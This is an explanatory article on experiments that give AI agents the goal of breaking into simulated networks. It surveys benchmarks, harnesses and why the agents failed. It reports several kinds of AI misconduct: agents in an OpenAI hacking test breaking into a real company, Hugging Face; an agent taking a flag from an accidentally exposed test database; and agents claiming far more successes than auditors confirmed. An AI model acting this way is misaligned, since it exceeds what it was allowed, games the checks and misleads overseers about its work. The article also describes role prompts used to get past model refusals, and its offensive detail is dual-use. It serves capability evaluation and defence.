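# Early experiments in giving AI agents the goal of breaking into a network

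## What it means to give an AI agent a network to break into

Since 2023, researchers have run experiments in which they give an AI agent a broad goal, such as taking over a test network or stealing data from it, and record how far it gets. An AI agent here is a language model that repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, without human direction. The target is usually a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines where researchers can try attacks safely. Researchers want to learn whether an AI system can carry out a whole cyberattack on its own, not just help a person with parts of one.

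The idea comes from penetration testing, an ordinary security service in which an organisation hires specialists to attack its own systems within agreed limits and report weaknesses before criminals find them. The client often sets an objective, such as reaching the payroll database, and leaves the testers to work out a route. The AI experiments give this kind of objective to a language model instead of human testers. A client commissions a penetration test to learn about its network, but the researchers usually know the network already, because they built it, and want to learn about the attacker.

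### The stages of an intrusion

Intrusions into company networks tend to go through the same few stages. The 2017 theft of data from Equifax, one of the three big US credit reporting companies, is a well-documented example.

An attacker starts by finding machines, often with a scanning program. *Data Protection* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office's review of the Equifax breach, explains that these programs map a network and show where the interesting data might be. Some scanners search the whole internet for computers running a version of a program with a known flaw, and Equifax had such a computer. In the spring of 2017, its security staff alerted more than 400 people to a flaw in a common piece of web software, told them to install the fix and held a meeting about it, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek, but nobody installed the fix on the online portal where consumers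 disputed entries in their credit records.

On 13 May attackers got into that portal and left hidden programs that let them control it from outside. This was their foothold, an attacker's first working access to a machine inside the target network. A foothold is often of little use by itself, because machines that face the internet seldom hold what the attacker came for.

An intruder next looks for passwords. The Equifax attackers found a file of unencrypted login details and used them to reach data well beyond the portal. Security specialists call using one compromised machine to reach others lateral movement. Barriers between parts of a network can stop an intruder at this stage, but Equifax's were poor. GAO found that the company's own investigation listed the way it separated access to its databases as one of four main factors in the breach.

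The critical asset is the machine or data set that the attacker is meant to reach. At Equifax it was personal information on 148 million people, nearly half the US population, by the final count in the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018). Equifax did not see the data leaving because it had let a security certificate lapse for 19 months. The hack lasted 76 days, according to Fortune's *Equifax hack lasted for 76 days, compromised 148 million people* (2018).

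Very little of this required rare skill. The flaw was public and the login details were in a file. The committee's Republican staff called the breach "entirely preventable", and GAO's auditors observe that off-the-shelf tools are usually enough for a successful attack. The attackers did have to see that a file found in one place gave them access to another, and to keep going until they reached something worth stealing. A news account, written in hindsight, presents the route as a straight line and leaves out the machines that led nowhere and the passwords that did not work. Some researchers have since put agents in a simulated version of the Equifax network, where such dead ends are a large part of what an agent has to deal with.

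### The loop and the harness

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To attack anything, it needs software around it, which researchers call the harness. The harness supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory.

In a typical run, the researchers write an opening instruction that states the goal, the limits and perhaps some hints. The harness passes it to the model, the model writes a command, and the harness runs that command on a computer connected to the range. The harness then adds the output to the text the model reads, whether it is a list of machines, an error message or ten pages of logs, and the model writes its next command. This continues, sometimes for hundreds of turns, until the agent reaches the goal, stops trying or uses up its allowance of time or text.

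*Forewarned is Forearmed*, a survey of attack agents by Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), divides such an agent into five parts: the model, perception, memory, planning, and tools. Perception turns the outside world into input the model can use, such as scan results, program code or a screenshot. Memory probably causes the most trouble over a long attack. The model retains general knowledge of software flaws and attack methods from its training, but what it learned an hour ago about this particular network is held in the context window, which is the most text it can take in at once. Among the models that Xu and colleagues compared in May 2025, the window ranged from about 33,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) to a million.

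The output of a few long scans can fill a small context window. The harness must then drop or summarise older text, and a password the agent found earlier may be lost. A better harness might have saved the password in a separate notes file. An experiment therefore always tests a model and a harness together, and when an agent fails, it can be hard to tell whether the model couldn't do the step or the harness gave it no decent way to do it.

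### Why a network is harder than a puzzle

The simplest hacking test to give an agent is a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a self-contained security puzzle that the player solves by finding a hidden string of text. Human hackers have long competed at these. They suit AI testing because a computer can check whether the string is correct. Models got better at them quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one CTF exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

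The player of a puzzle knows before starting that there is a flaw somewhere in the material provided, that a solution exists, and that the puzzle's author has left out most of what doesn't matter. On a cyber range, the agent has to plan the attack, chain many steps together and recover when something fails, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news site's account of one such test.

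Suppose researchers gave an agent a copy of the Equifax network and told it to steal the consumer records. The instruction doesn't mention a dispute portal or a file of login details, so the agent has to come up with its own subgoals without knowing which will work. It could keep searching the first machine or try the next one, and it could spend an hour on a flaw that doesn't exist. Once it finds the login details, it has to keep track of them, try them in sensible places and remember which ones it has tried. When a login fails, the agent has to work out why, because the wrong conclusion can lead it to abandon the one route that works. The password may be wrong, or it may be for a different machine, or the agent may have mistyped the command.

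Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, built its benchmark *CyScenarioBench* around this difference. The benchmark separates single tasks from paths, which are sequences of several steps, and from campaigns, which are full attacks with several possible routes and considerable uncertainty. Irregular takes the decisions that attackers faced in real incidents and builds new networks around them, so that a model cannot succeed by remembering a published solution. Some scenarios include simulated employees who vary in how easily they fall for a trick. Irregular reports that models often do well at individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or repair their own errors. It gives lateral movement as an example of work that takes more than a string of single steps, because the attacker must keep track of which login details open which machines and decide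 when to move on.

The company's description of the benchmark gives no figures for that claim, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, on a 2026 OpenAI model, gives some. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 isolated challenges at least once. Its average success rate on the multi-step scenarios was 59%, up from 27% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors the isolated challenges because "at least once" is a much more lenient measure than an average over attempts. It is consistent with the claim but doesn't show the size of the gap between the two kinds of task.

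An agent's rate of end-to-end success (reaching the final goal in a single run without human help) is likely to be lower than its success rate on individual steps. If an attack needs twenty steps in a row, the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, and any failure ends the attack, its chance of end-to-end success is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the agent can notice each failure and retry that step once with the same odds, its chance per step rises to 99% and its chance of finishing the attack rises to about 82%, even though it is no better at any individual technique.

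Real attacks are more complicated than this calculation. Steps differ in difficulty, and a model that fails at something it doesn't understand is likely to fail the same way on a second try. A network may also offer several routes where a puzzle offers one, which helps the agent. Still, the calculation explains how a model could do well on puzzles and almost never finish a network, and why a modest improvement in reliability might later look like a sudden jump.

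### Why AI developers want to know

An AI system that handles single steps is a tool for people who already know how to plan an attack, and the number of those people is limited. A system that needs only the goal removes that limit, because a person with little skill could launch an attack and a skilled group could launch many at once. Developers also worry about what an agent might do without anyone asking for an attack. In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face.

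OpenAI's safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), cover the first concern by setting two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if, for example, it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, whose owners have closed off the usual weaknesses. It counts as Critical if it can find zero-days, software flaws that are unknown to the maker and have no fix, and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can devise a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal". This second criterion for Critical is the one that bears on these experiments.

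OpenAI's rules require safeguards against misuse before a High model is released. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release anything, and the company must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. OpenAI justifies the stricter treatment by the danger of new methods, which defenders cannot predict, and it counts its own infrastructure among the possible targets.

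OpenAI has not yet changed the wording. It was already rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it used the same criterion on 1 September, when it rated a model, Astra, Critical for the first time. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. The examples it gave were mostly about zero-days, including a chain of flaws that took over a hardened web browser. These relate to the first way of being Critical. Evidence for the second has to come from elsewhere, and the obvious way to get it is to give an agent a network and a goal.

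The criterion doesn't specify, though, how hardened the target must be, how many attempts the model gets, or how much a researcher can tell the agent before the goal stops being "high level". Researchers have to settle these questions for each experiment, and their choices can determine whether an agent appears helpless or dangerous.

The first agents researchers tested this way almost always failed. Thesis9 reports that before April 2026, no publicly released model had finished the attack even on The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended simulated network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December, two models with their safeguards switched off had taken over a hardened network in every completed run.

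## The first attempts, and how much the agents were told

In 2023 a language model could suggest an attack but could not carry one out, so a person had to type its suggestions into a real computer and paste back the results. Over the next two years researchers gradually removed that person, but the help they gave agents instead varied a lot. Some agents had a human adviser, some had a long written briefing, and some had little more than the target's address. Success rates from this period are hard to interpret without knowing what help the agents had.

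### A person at the keyboard

*PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is probably the best-known early experiment. It used 13 practice machines (seven easy, four medium and two hard) from HackTheBox and VulnHub, two websites where people learn hacking. The researchers split the known solution of each machine into steps, 182 in all. Three certified penetration testers then attacked the machines independently and wrote up their own solutions, so that the list of steps would allow for more than one route.

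The first attempts used three ordinary chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's Bard. A professional penetration tester described the target to the chatbot, carried out whatever it suggested and typed in the result. The testers had to follow the suggestions exactly, even when they could see a mistake, and add no comments of their own. They could, however, adapt instructions meant for an outdated version of a tool, and when the result was a picture, they had to put it into words.

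GPT-4 completed the attack on five of the 13 machines, Bard on two and GPT-3.5 on one. None of them completed it on a hard machine. GPT-4 still completed 95 of the 182 steps, just over half.

The chatbots kept losing the thread. They forgot what they had found earlier, and they tended to keep working on whatever had come up last. Deng and colleagues built PentestGPT to deal with this, by splitting the work among three separate conversations with the same model:

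- The reasoning module keeps a "task tree", an outline in nested bullet points of what the attack has tried, what it has found and what remains to do. After each result the model updates the outline, and a check makes sure that it has changed only the lowest-level entries, because one result shouldn't rewrite the whole plan. The model then picks the most promising open task.
- The generation module starts a fresh conversation with only that task in it, expands the task into smaller steps and turns those into exact commands.
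- The parsing module shortens the output of tools and the text of web pages before the other modules read them.

A person still ran every command and pasted in every result. The person could also ask the reasoning module questions or correct the outline if it was wrong.

One practice machine shows why the outline helped. To get in, an attacker needed both its file server, which let visitors upload files, and its website, which displayed files. GPT-4 by itself found the weakness in the file server but never connected it with the website. PentestGPT switched between the two, established that they held the same files, and told the tester to upload a program through the file server and run it through the website.

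PentestGPT, running on GPT-4, completed six of the seven easy machines, two of the four medium ones and neither of the two hard ones. It completed about 59% more steps than GPT-4 alone. When Deng and colleagues removed the reasoning module, the system completed only 53.6% as many steps as the full version, fewer than GPT-4 alone. So the gain came mostly from keeping good notes, since the model knew no more about hacking than before.

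Deng and colleagues also tried PentestGPT on ten machines then in HackTheBox's live competition, with five tries at each. It got into five of them (the paper's introduction gives four, but the run-by-run results show five). They counted a machine as solved if any try worked. Of the 50 tries, 17 succeeded. Using the model cost $131.50.

*Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) concludes that human intelligence played some part in PentestGPT's success, but can't say how large a part. It points to a published demonstration in which PentestGPT's author worked out, without the system's help, that a firewall was causing a tool to fail. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, likewise describe the operator as free to fix errors in the model's commands. The demonstration was separate from the benchmark, and the testers in the chatbot experiment worked under stricter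 rules. Still, a person who can tell whether a command failed because of a firewall or a typing error is supplying a skill that the model may lack. It seems safest to treat PentestGPT's scores as an upper limit on what GPT-4 could have done by itself in 2023.

### A person setting the sub-tasks

In *AutoPenBench*, Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024) let the agent run its own commands and measured how much a human adviser helped. Their benchmark has 33 capture-the-flag tasks. Twenty-two are exercises like those set in security courses, and the other 11 use flaws in real software that were publicly disclosed between 2014 and 2024. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could take up to 30 steps on an exercise and 60 on a real flaw.

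The unaided agent received a role as a player in a capture-the-flag contest, its own address, the range of addresses it was working in, and a description of the task. The role was there partly to get around the model's refusal to help with hacking, but this didn't always work. When Gioacchini and colleagues ran several models five times each on one of the simplest tasks, OpenAI's o1-preview failed every time, mainly because its safeguards detected the trick. Some of the zero scores from these years therefore reflect refusals and don't show whether the model could have done the task.

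In the assisted version, a person broke the goal into sub-tasks and gave them to the agent one at a time. The agent worked on each one alone and wrote a report, which the person read before writing the next sub-task. In the example Gioacchini and colleagues print, the person first asks the agent to find the target and the services running on it, then to get in as a particular user, then to look for a weak setting. Later the person tells the agent that it has made a mistake and isn't an administrator yet, and asks it to try again.

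The unaided agent solved six of the 22 exercises and one of the 11 real flaws, or 21% of the tasks. The assisted agent solved 13 exercises and eight real flaws, or 64%.

The adviser's knowledge doesn't account for all of that big difference. The harness also wiped the agent's memory at the end of each sub-task and replaced it with the short report, so the assisted agent had much less old text to read. Gioacchini and colleagues count this among the advantages of the assisted version. Because the guidance and the memory changed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

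The help made a difference in identifying the flaws. On the 11 real flaws, the unaided agent always found the target machine but identified the right flaw only about half the time. It tended to accept the first scan's description of a service without looking at the software behind it. The assisted agent identified all 11. A person may not need to know much about the flaw to help by telling the agent to keep looking when it is about to move on.

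Even with the adviser's help, the agent failed some exercises. One exercise called for an attack on a command that changes a database, but the agent kept repeating an attack meant for a command that only reads one. It solved only one of the four code-breaking exercises, while the unaided agent had solved none.

Advice written in advance seems to help an agent less than advice from someone who can see when a step has failed. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a test of four openly available models on ten HackTheBox machines. The testers told the agent about the target environment, the types of weakness it contained and the intermediate steps. Even with ten tries, none of the models fully took over any machine, though on average they completed between 41% and 54% of the steps. These agents had the steps from the start, whereas the AutoPenBench adviser wrote each one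 after seeing how the last had gone. That explains only part of the difference in results, because the models and machines were different too.

### Alone with one server

Meta removed the person from the process entirely. In 2024 it tested its Llama 3 models for dangerous abilities, and *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes two hacking experiments.

In the first experiment, researchers used a simple command loop to connect a model to an attacking computer, and targeted a single Windows server with known weaknesses. The test imitated the stages of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. The model had to scan the server, find a weakness, exploit it, then keep its access and do damage.

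Over 85 runs, the model was good at finding open services and sometimes recognised a weakness, but every attempt to use one failed. Wan and colleagues also report that at the fourth and last stage the model showed no ability to keep its access or affect machines afterwards, but this adds little, since an agent that never gets in has no access to keep.

The scoring was generous in that runs got credit for individual challenges. Three language models judged which challenges, grouped by sophistication, each run had completed. The smaller Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, completed more than half of the least sophisticated ones. This is compatible with zero break-ins if those challenges were mostly scanning. Some models spent their time on ambitious moves such as lateral movement, while others stuck to simple scanning, which was more likely to work.

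Wan and colleagues concluded that the risk of Llama 3 attacking networks by itself was low. They acknowledged that they hadn't tried more elaborate prompting, extra training or a better harness, and that a skilled attacker who used these might get further. Their result applies to Llama 3 in a bare loop, which was a reasonable first thing to test in 2024.

The second experiment tested whether Llama 3 405B, the larger model, made people better attackers. Sixty-two Meta employees volunteered. Half were professionals in attacking systems, and half had a technical background but no security expertise. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge without the model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with its help.

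With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with it, and one took comfort that "the AI is as bad as I am" at such machines. Neither difference in phases completed was statistically significant, and no novice finished either challenge.

The study found "no significant benefit", which rules out Llama 3 turning novices into competent attackers, but a moderate benefit to them could easily have gone unnoticed. Scores varied so much from person to person that, as Wan and colleagues say, only a large effect would have stood out. Everyone also did the challenge without the model first, so practice could have raised the second score. Some volunteers were running late for meetings, and some waited for the model to finish long answers so that the observers could record them, which could have lowered it.

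### Inside a company network

The earlier experiments had agents attack one machine at a time, or close to it. Happe and Cito put their agent inside a simulated company network with several servers and many user accounts, and ran it without human involvement.

The network ran on Active Directory, the Microsoft system that most large companies use to manage accounts and control what each one can access. A company groups its accounts and machines into domains, and an attacker who becomes administrator of a domain controls everything in it. Penetration testers often start from a computer that the client has connected to the internal network. They call this an assumed breach, because the client assumes an attacker will eventually get that far and wants to learn what would happen next. A human tester usually aims to become an administrator of the domain, or of all the domains.

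Happe and Cito used Game of Active Directory, a public practice network with five Windows servers in three domains. Simulated users produce background traffic, and the builders deliberately left many weaknesses in the network. The solutions are online, so the model might have seen them in training. Happe and Cito checked the logs for signs of this, such as the agent using a password before finding it, and saw none.

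OpenAI's o1 planned the attack and kept a task tree borrowed from PentestGPT. GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, turned each task into commands and ran them.

Nobody helped during a run, but the agent had a lot of help before it started. The written briefing covered:

- its role as a professional tester, and two established models of how attackers proceed
- the range of addresses to attack, and several addresses to leave alone
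- a list of likely usernames, as if someone had already gathered them from public sources
- permission to crack stolen passwords on its own computer with a well-known word list, and a ban on guessing passwords in bulk against live accounts
- advice on particular tools, including which of two similar programs was more stable and how to write its options.

The briefing even gave the year the company had set up its directory, 2022, so the agent tried passwords that combined a season with that year. It also noticed the *Game of Thrones* theme and invented passwords to suit the characters. Penetration testers who saw this were impressed, because real employees choose passwords in much the same way.

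Happe and Cito ran the agent six times, for two hours each. It took over between one and three accounts per run, and five different accounts in total. It got into one, belonging to a user called Missandei, by obtaining a scrambled version of the password from the login system and cracking it. Another password, Jeor Mormont's, was in a script left in a shared folder, and the agent spotted it every time it read that file. Ordinary scanning programs can list such files, but they don't interpret the contents and use them in the next attack.

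The agent never gained control of a domain, and the results list only accounts and unfinished leads. It suspected weaknesses in the database servers but never exploited them. It kept trying to crack the password of a database service account, but the password was too strong. It also found a second script with an encrypted password that it couldn't decode. A message it found between two users contained the word "Needle", which a human player might have tried as a password, but the agent didn't add it to its list.

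On average, 6.5 leads remained open when the two hours ran out. In every run, the agent wasted time by repeatedly assigning itself at least one task it was stuck on. Of its commands, 35.9% were invalid, though it often fixed them after reading the error message. Happe and Cito think the open leads justify longer runs. They stopped at six runs, after two in a row had turned up nothing new, so more runs of the same length would probably have added little.

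The agent's model fees averaged $17.47 per compromised account, which was cheap compared with a human tester's hourly rate. But an ordinary user's account is mainly useful for gaining further access, and a human tester who compromised five accounts but not the domain would have fairly little to report. The result was still notable for early 2025 because the agent had combined information from several machines, and the Llama models had not broken into any.

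### What a general goal was in practice

All these researchers gave their agents a goal and left the method at least partly open. But a "general" goal could come with very different amounts of information. An address range narrows where the agent has to look, and implies that there is something worth finding there. With a named target, the agent doesn't have to choose among machines. A hint about the weakness removes most of the search, and finding a flag confirms that the agent has succeeded. Several later experiments varied one of these and kept the rest more or less fixed.

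*Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Irregular and the cloud security company Wiz, has the clearest comparison for named targets. They built ten websites, each with a weakness modelled on a real incident at a company such as an airline or a bank. In mid to late 2025 they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the directed version, the agent got the address of one website and had to find the weakness, exploit it and retrieve a flag.

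Each model solved the same nine of the ten. Six of these cost less than a dollar per success, including the cost of failed runs, and the other three cost one to ten dollars. On those three, 30% to 60% of runs succeeded, so "solved" means a few tries would normally be enough.

Then Wiz and Irregular gave the agents the web domain that hosted all the challenges and told them to find weaknesses anywhere in it. The agents no longer solved all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped from site to site, checked for superficial problems and often left before following up a good lead. An experienced human tester, by contrast, concentrated on the places that looked promising.

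The same models, facing the same weaknesses, did noticeably worse once they had to decide where to look. The cost rose only modestly in absolute terms, staying under about ten dollars per success. But this was a mild version of the problem, because each of the domain's ten sites had a serious flaw, and such flaws are much harder to find in an ordinary company's network. The agents could also still tell from the flags when they had succeeded.

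Wiz Research and Irregular consider the flags important. They observed that agents without flags report weaknesses that don't exist, exaggerate minor ones and have trouble telling useful access from noise. A flag also keeps an agent working when it might otherwise stop after a few interesting discoveries.

*From Assistant to Agent* (2026) shows the size of this problem in an audit of 360 runs by current systems. The systems claimed 132 successes, but the auditors confirmed only 69. Some systems had treated a weak observation as proof, and others had guessed the answer or reached it by a method that didn't count. An agent with a broad goal and no flag has to judge for itself whether it has finished, and these results suggest it is wrong about half the time when it thinks it has.

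A flag can also change what the agent is trying to do. In one of Wiz and Irregular's runs, the designers wanted an agent to break into a website, but the goal they set was to obtain a string of text. After running out of ideas for attacking the website, the agent explored the test environment and found a database of the testing system that had been left open by mistake. It took the flag from the database and submitted it. The designers later closed off this route.

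More information doesn't always help an agent. Wiz and Irregular also tried one on a real incident at one of Wiz's customers, where an intruder had got in through a server that appeared to show only an error page. They gave the agent three directories found in an initial search. It made about 500 tool calls in an hour, nearly all of them elaborate attacks on what it had been shown, and found nothing. A human investigator then ran a much broader search and within about five minutes found an administration page that still accepted its default password. The comparison wasn't fair, because the investigator had watched the agent fail and used a list of possible locations nearly six times as long as the one used to find the three directories. But the agent treated those directories as the whole problem, which illustrates how a hint can make an agent search too narrowly.

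The tenth website, which no model solved, may be a milder case of the same thing. The password needed to attack it was in the history of some public code on a different website, but the agents kept attacking the site whose address they had.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, tried to measure how much it helps an attack agent to know the flaw it should exploit. They ran five openly available agents, all using Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 flawed web applications. Each agent first had to identify the flaw. If it failed, the researchers told it what the flaw was and let it go on to the attack.

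By themselves, the agents named the right flaw 48% to 58% of the time. Once they knew the flaw, they exploited it 48% to 66% of the time. Yu and colleagues then repeated the experiment, giving the agents a reference library that included working examples of attacks. With the library, the agents named 84% to 90% of the flaws and exploited 62% to 90%.

According to the paper's abstract, finding flaws is the bottleneck, because agents had 90% success in exploiting them but only roughly 50% in finding them. But the agents had the library for the first figure and not for the second. Under equal conditions the gap mostly disappears. The agent that exploited 90% of the flaws with the library also identified 90% with it, and two of the five agents did no better at exploiting than at finding when they had no library. Being told the name of the flaw helped less than it might seem, since agents given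 only the name still failed between a third and half of the time. Giving agents examples to copy made a big difference to both finding and exploiting flaws.

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* that earlier tests told agents too much. They say that AutoPenBench often gave agents the name and version of the vulnerable software, or told them where to start, and that another benchmark, CVEBench, sometimes included instructions for the attack itself. If they are right, the 21% that AutoPenBench's agent scored in 2024 without human help was a result obtained with hints.

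### Little more than an address

Luo and colleagues designed their own test to tell the agent as little as possible. They told it that it was an experienced penetration tester with permission to attack, and gave it its own address and the target server's. Its goal was to obtain a remote command line, which would let it run commands on the server from outside. It had no list of usernames, no advice on its tools beyond the standard help pages, and no indication of what software the server ran.

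Luo and colleagues built 300 servers around 30 publicly known flaws in free software, each of which let an outsider run commands on the machine. Each flaw appeared on ten servers. On five of them, the vulnerable program ran alongside one program with no known flaw, and on the other five, alongside three. The agent therefore first had to work out which program was vulnerable. It had about 40 steps or 40 minutes for each try, and a server counted as broken into if one of three tries worked. Luo and colleagues used a check on the server, rather than the agent's own report, to establish whether the agent had a command line.

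They tested 19 models, released between June 2024 and December 2025. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, broke into 69.3% of the servers with one sound program and 68.7% of those with three. Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind. The worst, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B from September 2024, broke into 12.0% and 10.7%. Models' scores correlated strongly with their results on a broad benchmark of general ability, at 0.89 and 0.83 for the two kinds of server.

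The nearest comparison in AutoPenBench is the set of 11 real flaws, where GPT-4o by itself solved one. Both tests used known flaws and gave the agent a toolkit with ready-made attacks. The newer test was easier in that it allowed three tries, but harder in that it gave the agent less information. Easier servers are unlikely to explain a rise from one in eleven to more than two in three, so most of it is probably real progress. The newest model in the test is now a year old, and today's models would probably do better.

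The extra programs made little difference. The average success rate was only about 7% higher on the servers with one sound program than on those with three. Luo and colleagues take this to mean that the added noise is a modest obstacle for current models. That seems fair for one server, but three sound programs at a known address add little noise, because an agent can list everything on the machine with a single scan and try the candidates in turn. In Wiz and Irregular's broad test, the agents had whole websites to choose from, and that choice hurt their performance.

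Breaking into a network requires more of an agent in other ways. Each of the 300 servers is certain to have a flaw that lets an outsider in, the toolkit is likely to have an attack for it, and none of the servers requires a password stored on another machine. In a network, most machines may have no such flaw, and an agent may need a password stored on one machine to get into another. Happe and Cito's agent found and used such passwords for some accounts but not for others.

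The chance of failure also grows with each additional server, as it does with each step. If the outcomes were independent, the best model's success rate would give it about a 33% chance of breaking into three such servers in a row, even with three tries at each. Real networks can be easier to break into, because one administrator's password may open many machines, but an agent has to find that password first.

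Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their test ends with command-line access to one machine. They say a serious attack would still need to gain higher privileges, move to other machines, and get past traps and active defences. The Equifax attackers had reached the equivalent point when they got into the dispute portal, and they still had most of their work to do.

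## Where the attempts broke down

Singer, Lucas and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic built whole networks for agents to attack, which let them see failures that a test ending at one server would miss. Almost every attempt failed, and they went through the logs to find out why. Their paper, *Incalmo* (2025), has the most detailed account of these failures.

### Forty networks, three successes

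Their benchmark, MHBench, has 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. The researchers designed ten by hand, modeling some on real incidents such as the Equifax breach and others on standard layouts such as stars and chains. A program generated the other 30. For each, it created two to four subnetworks, marked as critical assets 30% of the machines that weren't exposed to the outside, and created a route from the attacker to each asset. It gave every link in a route a known software flaw or a mistake such as a password left in a readable file. A final check confirmed that an attacker could reach every asset.

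The agents had to steal data files in ten of the networks and take full control of key machines in the other 30. Nobody defended the networks, and their weaknesses had been published. Each network had at least one route that was guaranteed to work, though most had only one.

Singer and colleagues first tried several existing systems on ten of the networks. Three were harnesses in which a model ran its own commands, including the one Meta had used on Llama 3 and one with instructions written with help from an expert at a leading AI company. They also tried PentestGPT, with a person typing in whatever it suggested, and Caldera, an older attack program with a library of more than 1,000 actions and no language model. Only the harness with the expert's instructions got any data out, and it did so in two of the ten networks.

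The researchers then ran that harness with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on all 40 networks, giving it five tries of up to 75 minutes at each. The agent reached a critical asset in three of the networks. That count is generous, because reaching one asset in one try was enough. The agent didn't succeed in all five tries at any network, and its five tries combined never reached more than 24% of a network's assets.

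### How the researchers read the logs

Singer and colleagues wrote a reference solution for each of the ten networks. They mapped the attack as a set of states, such as controlling the first web server, and listed the tasks that lead from one state to the next. They also wrote working commands for each task and stored the output. For example, a successful scan for weaknesses prints the catalogue number of the flaw it finds, so an agent got credit for that task if its output contained the same number.

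By this measure, the agents completed between 1% and 30% of the tasks, depending on the model. The number of tasks this represents is unclear, because the paper gives 104 as the most any network required but 246 for the Equifax network.

Keyword matching can miss a task that an agent did in an unexpected way, so the researchers also checked the logs by hand. This was slow, and they counted errors in detail only in the two networks where the agents had done best, the Equifax copy and a chain of four layers. The percentages for the first two failures below come only from those networks. Errors may well have been more common in the other 38, where the agents made less progress.

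### Four failures

Between 47% and 90% of the agents' actions had no part in the reference solution. They guessed at login passwords, searched for badly configured files and attacked services that had no usable flaw. PentestGPT often suggested deleting the command history on the attacker's own computer to "cover its tracks", which could not have helped.

The range probably overstates how bad the agents' judgement was. Singer and colleagues counted an action as irrelevant if the reference solution never used that program on that machine. They checked by hand for alternative solutions, but the people who wrote the reference solution already knew the route. A good human tester who didn't know it would also try wrong passwords and look in empty folders, so some of the 47% must be ordinary exploration. But at 90%, an agent has few actions left for anything useful.

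**Relevant actions carried out wrongly.** In one run, Sonnet 4 targeted a flaw in the same web software that the Equifax attackers had exploited, but the attack failed because the model made a mistake in writing the long, intricate attack message. Singer and colleagues found mistakes of this kind in 6% to 41% of cases. Their text describes this as a share of the relevant tasks, but their chart's caption describes it as a share of all tasks. If the caption is right, at least three quarters of the relevant tasks went wrong in the worst case, since no more than 53% of all tasks were relevant.

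Sonnet 4 often lacked reliable control of the machines it captured. The Equifax attackers left hidden programs on the portal that let them send it further commands, but Sonnet 4 often repeated the original break-in every time it needed to run a command. A break-in doesn't always work twice, and commanding a machine that lies behind two others requires several break-ins to work in a row. At other times the agent used ordinary remote logins, which were good enough in the four-layer chain but failed in other networks, where common firewall settings blocked them.

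The harnesses mostly kept the full output of every command in the model's memory. In one run, Sonnet 4 issued 108 commands that produced 157,760 characters of output, or about 54,000 tokens. More than 30,000 of those characters were a list of file paths printed by one command. Sonnet 4 could take in about 200,000 tokens, so the harness didn't have to discard any of it. The more likely problem is that the few useful lines were hard to find among the rest. Singer and colleagues think such long records made it hard for the models to keep to a plan, though the logs alone aren't enough to prove it.

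### What an early mistake hides

These failures are difficult to rank because an agent that fails at an early step never attempts the later ones. If it botches the attack on the first web server in the Equifax copy, for example, it never sees the file of login details and can't try them on the 48 databases. Its log then contains one bad command and no evidence of whether it would have recognised the passwords or kept control of the machines they unlocked.

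Singer and colleagues saw unreliable control only in the harness with the expert's instructions, because no other system got far enough to have machines to control. The other agents may have been just as bad at controlling machines, or worse. Similarly, PentestGPT showed no sign of a long memory in these networks, but it never got beyond six commands before giving up, which is too few to tell whether it had one.

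Correcting the most common early error might raise the success rate a lot, or, in a long chain of steps, the agent might only get as far as the next problem. Singer and colleagues built a toolkit that addressed all four failures at once, so they didn't have to guess which mattered most.

### Why puzzle scores rose first

Over the same period, models became very good at security puzzles. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that scores on Cybench, a widely used set of capture-the-flag tasks, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. But Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model still scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, the company's set of multi-stage attacks.

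The four failures explain much of this. A model that gets better at puzzles will write fewer broken commands, but a puzzle that ends when the model finds the flag doesn't require it to keep control of one machine and use it to reach another. The model may also still choose targets poorly and forget, by the fifth machine, what it found on the first.

Irregular describes the models of late 2025 in much the same way. They often wrote correct commands, read logs well and suggested sensible next checks on a particular service. But they didn't keep an accurate picture of the whole network, and when one path was blocked they couldn't work out which other path to try.

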